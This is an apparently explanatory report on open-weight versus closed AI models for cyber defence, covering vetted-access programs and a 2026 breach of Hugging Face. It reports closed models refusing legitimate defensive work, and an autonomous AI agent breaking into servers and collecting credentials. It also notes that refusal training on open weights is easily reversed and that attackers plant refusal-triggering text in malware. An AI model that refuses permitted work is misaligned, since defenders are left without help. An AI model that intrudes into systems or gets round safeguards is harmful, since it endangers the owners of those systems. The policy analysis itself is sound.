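# Do defenders need open-weight AI models when closed frontier models are available to them?

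## The question, the two arguments and the terms they use

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private too, and everyone else uses the model through a service the developer controls. Both kinds of model can search code for flaws, draft repairs and reconstruct what an intruder did inside a network, but they can also help intruders. During 2026, AI companies, security specialists and governments argued over whether publishing the weights of capable models helps attackers or defenders more. A defender is anyone whose work prevents, detects or repairs harm, such as a volunteer who maintains software, an incident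 responder, a hospital's security team or a vaccine researcher.

Much of the argument concerns an ordinary situation in which a security team has a paid account with a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models in existence at the time) and another developer publishes the weights of a somewhat weaker model. The two sides disagree about how much the weaker model adds to what the team could already do. Critics of open release say it adds very little, and that most of the gain goes to people who could never have obtained a legitimate account. Proponents say a paid account leaves several of the team's needs unmet, however strong the model behind it.

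"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source in science means public code, data and methods, and that most "open" AI releases leave some of these out, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen data to change what it does well or what it refuses. Licence terms do little to prevent this. The paper cites the allegation that Chinese military users adapted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

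Access to closed models can be ordinary or vetted. Ordinary accounts are subject to the developer's safeguards against harmful use (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans). With vetted access, a developer lets people or organizations whose identity and purpose it has checked use a closed model, often with fewer refusals. Many defenders have only ordinary access, and some have neither kind, so whether "defenders have closed models" is true can depend on which kind of access the speaker means.

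### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

The method for comparing the two answers comes from earlier in the debate. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk an open model adds to the risk that closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already pose. They called this added risk marginal risk. An open model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little marginal risk if Wikipedia has the same facts. In their six-step procedure, the analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defenses that exist without them, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defenses could deal with it, and states the assumptions. They checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

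The baseline in this procedure can be a closed release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues recommended that comparison partly to stop analysts from assuming that a closed release is safe, since the safeguards on closed services can fail. They acknowledged that the framework offers no way to weigh the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risk. They discussed five categories of benefits, from scientific research to market competition, but the defense of computer systems is not one of them.

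The same subtraction gives the marginal defensive benefit, which is the protection that open release adds beyond what defenders could achieve with the closed and open models they can already use. Let T be the tools a defender can already use, m the newly released model, and P the protection the defender achieves with a given set of tools. The marginal defensive benefit of m is P(T + m) − P(T). Similarly, if A is the tools an attacker can already use and H is the harm that results from a given set of tools, the marginal risk is H(A + m) − H(A).

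An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a team's code contains 100 flaws. The closed model finds 80 of them, and the open model finds 60, including 55 that the closed model also found. Adding the open model therefore lets the team find five more flaws, though a demonstration of the open model alone would have suggested a gain of 60. Suppose also that a contract forbids the team from sending a third of the code to an outside server. The closed model is not in T for that third, so everything the open model finds there counts as a gain. A model that refuses a task is also not in T for that task.

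T also includes products that are neither frontier models nor open-weight models. In June 2026, when access to the newest closed models was uncertain, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that Aisle, an AI security company, had found six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Curl, a widely used open-source library. A defender with a good specialized product may gain little from either a closed frontier model or an open-weight one. For attackers, the corresponding entry in A is a substitute, which is another way to get an adequate version of the capability, such as a rival's model, a stolen copy or an older release. If a comparable open model is already in circulation, a second one adds less harm and, for the same reason, less protection.

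### The critics' argument

Few people put their names to a general case against open weights. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, looked for the leader of the opposition in August 2026 and reported that nobody admitted to the role; most AI safety organizations, he wrote, had stayed quietly neutral. The parts of the case nevertheless appear in the writing of government evaluators and closed-model developers. Assembled, they make this argument:

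1. Defenders who are able to make good use of a frontier model already have access to a closed one.
2. Closed models are stronger than open-weight models.
3. On closed services, developers monitor attackers or exclude them.
4. Nobody can recall weights after their release.
5. Therefore open release mostly adds capability for the people whom closed services exclude.

Premise 1 is factual, and one can test it by finding out who had what level of access to which model, and when. Kapoor and colleagues relied on a similar premise in 2024, when they judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. One of their assumptions was that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best detection tools. The critics' premise is narrower, because Kapoor and colleagues included tools based on open models.

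Premise 2 is also a factual claim, and evaluators have measured it for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the most capable models in its tests had always been closed, with the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind by mid-2026. This capability lag also supports the critics' argument, because AISI describes it as preparation time in which defenders with closed access can find and repair weaknesses before the same capability circulates without safeguards. Defenders without closed access cannot use that time, so its benefit depends on premise 1.

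Premise 3 is factual but harder to test, since a developer can count only the misuse it detects. Joshua Saxe, who writes on AI and security, gives the best reason to believe it in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that an attacker who slips past the account checks still leaves a log, which can later reveal methods and targets. Saxe thinks these logs deterred many attackers until June 2026, when the open-weight model GLM-5.2 gave them a capable agent they could run in private. But Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that a request to find a vulnerability is not in itself misuse. The developer has to sort honest requests from malicious ones when the wording may be identical, and it hurts defenders if it refuses an honest request or fulfills a malicious one.

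Nobody disputes premise 4. AISI adds that people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. The premise makes a mistaken release worse than a mistaken refusal to release, because the developer can correct only the refusal. It does not show who benefits from a release.

The conclusion, line 5, is a judgment about relative size, and the four premises alone do not establish it. It also requires an estimate of what the excluded people could already obtain, which is again the subtraction H(A + m) − H(A), and it requires that those people be able to run the model. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a dangerous deployment takes three components: the weights, a harness (the software that gives a model tools and lets it act) and the computing power to run it all. That is a fair point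 against the critics, though a poorly funded defender lacks the second and third components just as a poorly funded attacker does. Finally, the conclusion assumes that defenders want only capability from a model, and the proponents' case is mostly an argument against that assumption.

### What a closed account may fail to provide

Proponents usually name four needs: cost, customization, confidentiality and sovereignty. Events in 2026 drew attention to a fifth, which is help with legitimate work that closed models refuse.

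The cost argument starts from the fact that a defender has to examine everything an attacker might reach, while the attacker can pick a few places to try. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a September 2025 report by Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security concluded that running frontier models over all of a defender's systems may cost more than the defender can pay, even when an attacker can afford to run them against some of those systems. Running a downloaded model replaces the developer's fee with other costs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a study of the economics of finding and repairing flaws, counts engineering, maintenance, evaluation and validation among them, in addition to computing power. A cheap model that produces many false leads can raise the total bill, because someone must check them. The study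 recommends comparing the cost of the whole process at a fixed quality of result. This comparison favors open models most when they do a limited job, such as first-pass filtering or drafting patches.

Customization means changing the model to suit the task. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, but Kapoor and colleagues found it more restrictive and more expensive than working on the weights directly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that customization can serve languages and professional specialties that a commercial developer may see no reason to support. A security team might want a model that can read the team's own logging format, or a small one that does a single job well.

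Confidentiality is the need most closely tied to having the weights. Defenders who self-host a model, meaning they run it on hardware they control, send no prompts or data to its developer. This matters for patient records, unreleased source code, and evidence of a break-in, which may contain working passwords. Defenders lose this advantage if they rent the open model from a hosting company, as many users do, because the host then receives their data. The developer of a closed model can make contractual promises about how it stores and uses data. Whether those promises are enough depends on the law and on how much the defender trusts the developer.

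Sovereignty here means independence from a provider or a foreign government. AISI notes that a provider cannot alter or retire a copy of a model held by someone else. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute gave a broader version of the argument in October 2026, saying that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, which complicates the security version of the argument. A US or European defender who adopts one of these Chinese models no longer depends on an American service but has to trust weights that a Chinese developer trained.

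The fifth need drew wide attention in July 2026, when closed models refused to help Hugging Face, the main distribution site for open models, analyze a break-in to its systems. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter to readers that month, Andrew Ng took the incident as proof that guardrails can leave defenders without the help they need. Refusals are a narrower problem than the other four needs and perhaps easier to fix. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology supplier WWT, describes vetted-access programs at Anthropic and OpenAI that make models less likely to refuse authorized defensive work. It also reports that some attackers now plant text in their malware to trigger refusals when a defender submits it for analysis.

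These needs are not unique to defenders. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, lists lower cost, data privacy and control as the reasons organizations in general adopt open weights, and adds that many of them neglect the risks. A need also does not justify releasing a model's weights if something else can meet it. This reply predates the current dispute, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) evaluated "alternative methods for pursuing open-source objectives" as one of its three subjects. Possible alternatives are vetted access, private hosting by the developer, subsidized accounts and long-term service guarantees, but they must exist when the defender needs them and be open to that defender.

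### Who holds which position

The proponents' best-known statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24. It is cited here as Microsoft's because Microsoft hosts the full list of signatories. The letter was prompted by a report that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models. NVIDIA posted the first version with 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

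Most of the letter concerns competition, cost and customers' control over their own technology. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. On security, they write that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need "models with comparable capabilities". A critic could agree and reply that closed models are more than comparable. The signatories answer that relying on a few closed providers creates a few points of failure, which is an argument about dependence. Three days later, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gave a more direct answer, that defenders must be able to inspect, adapt and run a model on their own machines, above all during an emergency. The alliance's founders wrote that the world needs both open and closed models.

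Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a post on Anthropic's site. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, because few criminals are legitimate US businesses. He wanted tighter control of chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the reverse was at least as likely, with biology as his main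 worry, and said that testing before release should settle the matter.

So Amodei and the signatories disagree about less than the publicity suggested. They have not resolved what should happen when a model fails such a test. Alexander noticed that Amodei praised only models without dangerous capabilities, at a time when the industry expected open models to gain dangerous hacking skills within a year.

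Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, fits neither camp because he argues for both wide access to closed frontier models, with monitoring and rapid response to abuse, and more American open-weight releases. He thinks wide closed access favors defenders because attackers avoid services that log their activity. His support for open releases is harder to reconcile with this view, and he admits that stronger open models would give attackers more capability to use unobserved. He accepts this because he is more worried about Chinese-controlled models running commands on servers throughout the democracies. That is a reason to prefer American open models to Chinese ones, but it does not show that a defender with good access to a closed model needs an open one.

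Companies on both sides have a financial interest in the question. Nvidia sells the chips that every additional model needs. Replit, a signatory that builds its coding product on other companies' models, told Forlini (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026) that Chinese competition could put welcome pressure on prices. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to offer its shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position, yet OpenAI and Google also sell mainly closed models and signed anyway. Forlini guesses that OpenAI feared government control over which models a company may offer. These financial interests are a reason to check each side's factual premises, but they do not make the premises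 false.

Policy changed less than the July dispute might have suggested. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that US companies' open-weight models were exempt from the White House's voluntary review of new frontier models. By mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), Washington had chosen procurement bans and technical countermeasures over a general ban. Opinion changed somewhat more. After a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert reconsidered his own position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) and described that month as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize.

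### Different defenders, different gaps

Both sides treat "defenders" as one party, which makes both arguments look stronger than they are. Premise 1 describes a large firm fairly well. A bank or cloud provider can pay for frontier models, has lawyers to negotiate data terms and has a reasonable chance of getting vetted access. It also has the engineers and hardware to self-host. The organizations best equipped to run an open model are therefore often the ones that least need it for raw capability, and they would gain mainly confidentiality and customization.

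A small organization, such as a clinic or a town council, may have an ordinary account or none. Free weights do not help it much directly. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 runs on eight H200s (Nvidia data-center chips), and a clinic has neither those chips nor the staff to maintain them. It would more likely use an open model through a security vendor's product, so the question for such defenders is whether open weights make those products cheaper or better.

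Many of the people who maintain the open-source software that companies depend on are unpaid volunteers. Their code is already public, so they need confidentiality mainly while a newly found flaw is unfixed. Price matters more to them, and the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* stresses that open weights let users avoid paying frontier prices for routine work. A free account for a closed model would serve many maintainers just as well, if someone offered it and kept it available.

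For governments outside the United States and China, the main concern is sovereignty. Yadav, in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, observes that vetted-access programs reach few organizations in the developing world, and only by invitation, and concludes that most nations will have to build their cyber defense on open models. Even with generous access, such a government would depend on a foreign company and on the government that regulates that company.

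### Five questions for each case

General arguments cannot settle which of these defenders gains from a release, or how much. Particular cases can, if one puts the same questions to each:

1. Which defenders had access to closed models, and was it ordinary or vetted access?
2. What did that access fail to give them? A high price, a refusal and a ban on sending data abroad are different failures with different cures.
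3. Did open weights fill the gap in practice? A model that could have helped is weaker evidence than one that a defender actually used.
4. Could a closed remedy have filled the same gap, and was it available in time?
5. What did attackers gain from the same weights, beyond what their existing tools and substitutes already gave them?

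## Vetted access to closed models: Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

By late 2026 the critics' first premise, that capable defenders already have a strong closed model, was close to true for organizations vetted by Anthropic or OpenAI. Each company had built a program that gives these organizations models the public either cannot use at all or can use only with most security work blocked. These programs are the best evidence the critics have. Firefox's developers used one of the models to find and fix hundreds of flaws. If AISI's estimate of the capability lag is right, they did this months before they could have downloaded a comparable open-weight model.

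### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, around Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is very good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). The company thought the model too dangerous for general release and gave it instead to about 50 organizations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, describes much of the process. For a typical partner it goes like this:

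1. Anthropic chooses the organization, chiefly by how much harm an attack on its code could do.
2. The organization pays for its use of the model. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, five times its price for the public model Claude Opus 4.6.
3. The organization runs the model on its own code through a harness that maps the code, starts subordinate agents to search it, sorts what they find and writes reports.
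4. Its engineers check the reports, write fixes and ship them to users.

Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, and people outside the program then carry out the fourth step. Anthropic or one of six security firms first reproduces the flaw, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a fix exists and writes to the maintainers. The industry custom is for the finder to keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears.

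In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries and required each to meet its security standards before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, named 14 countries friendly to the United States, including Canada, France, India and South Korea. Admission could be slow even for a public body, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was reportedly still negotiating its terms of access two months after the project launched, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

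On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, to which customers' security teams can apply. Blanco (2026), in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, lists the three new tiers as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access (a red team attacks a system with its owner's permission). All three include Claude Mythos 5.1. In its announcement, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". This matters for the critics' premise, because it means a defender with only an ordinary account lacks a frontier model for much of the job.

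### How Trusted Access for Cyber works

OpenAI set out to vet many applicants rather than pick a few, as Anthropic did. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced $10 million in credits for using its models. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI added tiers that gave more capable tools to users who passed stricter checks. The top tier offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer sensitive security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) presented this wider access as a deliberate contrast with Anthropic's short list.

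OpenAI set three levels of access for the next model, GPT-5.5. A default account has the standard safeguards. Trusted Access allows most defensive work in authorized environments, including code review, malware analysis and patch testing. GPT-5.5-Cyber is the most permissive and comes with stronger verification and tighter account controls. OpenAI also requires phishing-resistant login, presumably because anyone who takes over a vetted account gains its permissions.

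OpenAI later brought its vetted access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive tasks with the company's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for riskier work such as penetration testing, which simulates an attack. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in September. By June, OpenAI also had partnerships with seven national governments and with EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). NATO, one of the largest known users, has consumed up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. OpenAI sets its own prices, but that much text would cost $7.5 million a month at Mythos Preview's input price, which gives an idea of what a well-funded defender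 can use.

Most organizations will use these models through an intermediary. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that consultancies and security vendors, such as Accenture and CrowdStrike, use the models on behalf of their customers. The customers receive the findings and help with repairs, but not access to the models.

OpenAI promised $1 billion in September to defenders who cannot pay, and it wants recipients to use the commitment within six months. Water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the commitment is made up of credits, access and training, not cash. Credits greatly help teams that lack a model but do little for those short of staff.

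### The case for a head start

Both programs follow a strategy called differential access, in which a developer shapes who can use a risky capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The developer can promote a weak capability to everybody, and may even publish the weights. It can limit a stronger one to users it has checked, and the strongest to a handful of defenders who can keep it secure. On this view, open release is one option among several, and it stops being the right one when a model becomes dangerous enough.

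The argument for the stricter settings is the same as AISI's argument about the capability lag: defenders can use the time to prepare. The head start can be temporary because once a defender repairs a flaw and users install the fix, no attacker can exploit that flaw against them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months.

A little notation shows what the head start depends on. Let F be the number of flaws that the model can find in some body of software, r the number that its maintainers can repair in a month, and L the head start in months. The flaws removed before attackers catch up then number at most

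min(F, r × L).

Better models raise F, and secrecy or vetting can lengthen L. If r is low, neither helps much.

Differential access also gives a good reason for starting with a short list. When a vendor fixes a flaw in a hospital's browser or operating system, the hospital gets the fix with its next update, without needing an account, a model or a security engineer. An answer to the critics therefore has to identify, rather than just count, the defenders outside Glasswing whose problems the insiders' fixes do not solve, such as a badly configured network, software written in-house, or an intruder who is already inside.

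### What Mozilla and other partners achieved

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, 180 of these were rated "sec-high", Mozilla's label for serious flaws. Shortly before, a two-week search with Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026.

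Some of the increase since Opus 4.6 may come from Mozilla's engineering, so these numbers do not isolate the model's effect. Mozilla ran its search through a system built on its existing infrastructure for fuzzing (feeding a program odd inputs until something breaks). The system generated test cases, removed duplicates, tracked each bug, checked the patch and prepared it for release. Few organizations have a comparable system. Still, Mozilla is the kind of defender the critics have in mind. Its vetted access met its need, and users got the fixes. Its code is public, so confidentiality was a minor concern. An open-weight model that was weaker in April would probably have added little.

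Other partners reported similar gains. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team judged the false-alarm rate to be lower than human testers'. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, by the anonymous commentator claudenews (2026), quotes an Anthropic figure of 129,000 verified findings and rightly warns that verified flaws may still need to be fixed.

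### What the public ledger shows

Outsiders can follow the rest of the process only for open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what it has reported there. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has reviewed it several times. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers the edition of November 2, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown of the entries:

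| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn entries | 419 |
| Entries left after these deductions | 5,276 |
| Of these, reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of these, not yet reported | 193 |
| Of these, marked fixed | 217 |

The fixed entries make up 4% of the 5,276 and 0.6% of all findings. The trend looks worse than those totals, because between early September and early November Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed. Duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 over the same period, which Garrity attributes to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while the reports are pending.

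However, the figure of 217 undercounts the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's review, found 629 flaws on Anthropic's dashboard for which the maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had answered the report. VulnCheck separately attributes 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) to Anthropic. The ledger also omits anything that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repaired in their own products. Using the highest count, 629, projects had fixed about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws that the dashboard listed as reported, which is much better than the headline result but still poor after seven months.

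Garrity also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because the program exists to get flaws repaired before anyone exploits them. The number would be low whether the program had worked or the flaws had never mattered.

His doubts about accuracy are better supported. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the basis for that rate: outside reviewers had checked 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and judged 6,009 genuine. The rate counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as genuine. By contrast, the maintainer of curl, Daniel Stenberg, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six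 as minor and had nine still to assess. Curl may be an unfair test, because so many tools have already searched it that few serious flaws are likely to remain, but its maintainers still had to read the reports. Since late October they have accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because too many were arriving.

### Repair as the bottleneck

In May, Anthropic said it had reported 530 serious bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

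In the same update, Anthropic said that companies using Claude Security, a product that ran on the public model Opus 4.7, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Businesses fixing their own code with this weaker model had therefore made over three times as many repairs as Anthropic's reports to open-source projects had produced by November. The two sets of flaws may differ a lot in difficulty and importance, but the gap is hard to explain by the strength of the models. The businesses had paid engineers who knew the code and could change it without asking anybody, whereas most open-source fixes wait for a volunteer.

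The cost model in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* makes the same point in terms of money. Let N be the number of candidate reports and π the fraction that are real flaws. The study adds up the cost of generating the candidates (C_G), validating them (C_V), preparing fixes (C_R), and reviewing and shipping the fixes (C_T):

cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π).

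In an invented example, a model charges $20 to generate each candidate flaw, and a person takes two hours to validate it. Half of the candidates are real, and each real flaw takes another eight hours to repair and review. At $100 an hour, an accepted fix costs (20 + 200)/0.5 + 800 = $1,240. With an equally accurate free model, it would cost $1,200. With a model that charged $20 but was right nine times out of ten, it would cost about $1,044, because people would spend less time on false reports. A defender should then prefer the more accurate model, which is usually the closed one. If that model charged $500 per candidate, the free model would be cheaper overall. In either case, each real flaw still takes eight hours to repair and review, and a volunteer does that work without pay.

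Another model that only finds flaws therefore adds almost nothing to the defense of a project with a long backlog. Critics cannot count findings as protection, nor can proponents assume that publishing weights would have got more of the 5,087 reported flaws fixed. A model can help such a project only if it does some of the checking and repairing well enough to save the maintainers time. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. KIberblick, which runs a small search service of its own, checked each of 120 findings and attached evidence before reporting it. The projects have fixed 80% of them, which KIberblick attributes to this care.

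The ledger also provides a rough test of the head-start argument. In about seven months, the top of AISI's range for the capability lag, open-source maintainers fixed 629 of the flaws that Anthropic had found for them. In the notation above, r × L was far below F, and most of the head start went unused.

### Objections to letting a vendor choose

Even if repair were no obstacle, the programs let private companies make decisions that affect the public. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who counts as a defender, what work is legitimate and how much evidence an applicant must give. The claudenews commentary accepts this as unavoidable but worries about how much discretion the companies have. The developers also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Security vendors with access can put the models into products that competitors without access cannot match. Anthropic sells its own security product,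 so it vets some of its competitors. Opening the programs to applications has reduced this problem but not removed it, because the developer still decides on each application.

Outsiders also cannot check most of the claims. A researcher without Mythos cannot rerun a search to see what it finds, what it misses or how often it is wrong, and the partners' results are private. Delayed disclosure justifies withholding details for some months, but not leaving most of 129,000 findings permanently unexplained. Anyone can rerun a search made with an open-weight model if the searcher publishes the harness and settings. Partly for this reason, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that defenders cannot safely depend on a few frontier providers.

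Vetting can also make the confidentiality problem worse. According to claudenews, Anthropic requires organizations in its program to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, with exceptions for certain customers and models. Developers have reason to monitor these accounts closely, because they can be used to do more harm. But defenders must then accept more surveillance to get fewer refusals, and organizations whose contracts or laws forbid the retention cannot accept those terms. Vetting also does not guarantee continued access. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order.

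### Small organizations and volunteer maintainers

Anthropic wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If we take 200,000 as a low reading of that phrase, OpenAI's 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in September were 1% of the total. The $1 billion, divided equally among 200,000 defenders, would give each a one-time $5,000. OpenAI and Anthropic will admit more organizations, but to meet the need they would have to admit a hundred times as many, and most of the new ones would have no security team to use what they got.

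OpenAI wants to reach small defenders through intermediaries and has asked governments for help. Its April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, rejected both releasing models without restrictions and confining them to a few organizations. It suggested that hospitals, school districts and water utilities that could not run a frontier model themselves rely on managed security providers, which look after other organizations' systems for a fee. In August, more than 150 organizations, including Anthropic and Hugging Face, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which asked governments to speed up trusted access and fund the protection of essential services.

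OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint published on October 21, goes further. It argues that there is a brief "defender's window" before strong offensive tools become widely available, and that governments should use it to get advanced AI to defenders. It proposes that governments help modernize cyber defenses and strengthen public institutions. It also lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as problems to tackle alongside access, which is sensible given the Glasswing ledger. Governments would require developers, companies that host models, companies that build on them and users to secure the systems they control. The blueprint counts companies that rent out open-weight models as hosts, so OpenAI is proposing duties for some of its competitors as well as for itself.

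For a clinic or a town council, the intermediary route looks workable. These organizations need someone to check their configuration, install updates and respond to alarms, and they have no particular reason to hold the model account themselves. OpenAI is testing a version of this with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of US public-sector organizations, by combining access with training and hands-on help. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the equivalent body for healthcare, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidized access could bring essential capabilities to the "last mile". The risk is that a break-in at one provider exposes all of its customers, and TechInformed warns that the plan moves responsibility for oversight onto these providers. The free credits also last only six months, so a water utility that builds its defenses around them will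 then need another source of money.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that gives any project that joins regular free scans by the company's strongest models. Volunteer maintainers therefore need neither vetted access nor hardware, which removes cost as an argument for open weights in this task, as long as Anthropic keeps paying. But maintainers still have to find people to read the results. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in its scans and reviewed about 6,000, and it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, in announcing its wider Cyber Mission the same day, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

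Both companies now fund some help for open-source maintainers. Anthropic supports Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps them process bug reports, and OpenAI helps fund Patch the Planet, which helps them manage and repair flaws found with AI. Most volunteer maintainers would benefit more from an hour of a competent reviewer's time than from access to any model, open or closed.

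## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, where hosted models refused the investigators

Glasswing's partners mostly look for flaws before anyone exploits them. Their fixes come too late for an organization that already has an intruder in its network. Its investigators must quickly work out what the intruder touched, and much of their evidence is attack commands. Hugging Face's security team was in this position in July 2026. Closed models refused to help, so the team used GLM-5.2 instead, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the episode made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders.

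### From the break-in to OpenAI's admission

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets people upload. Over a weekend in July, an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of these servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the agent then gained wider privileges, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers). It reached a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

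The company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, detected the agent from several signals taken together. The responders closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Establishing what the agent had done was a large job because it had performed tens of thousands of automated actions and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The responders needed a timeline, a list of traces that would reveal the same intruder elsewhere, and a record of every credential the agent had touched. They also had to separate decoy activity from the real damage.

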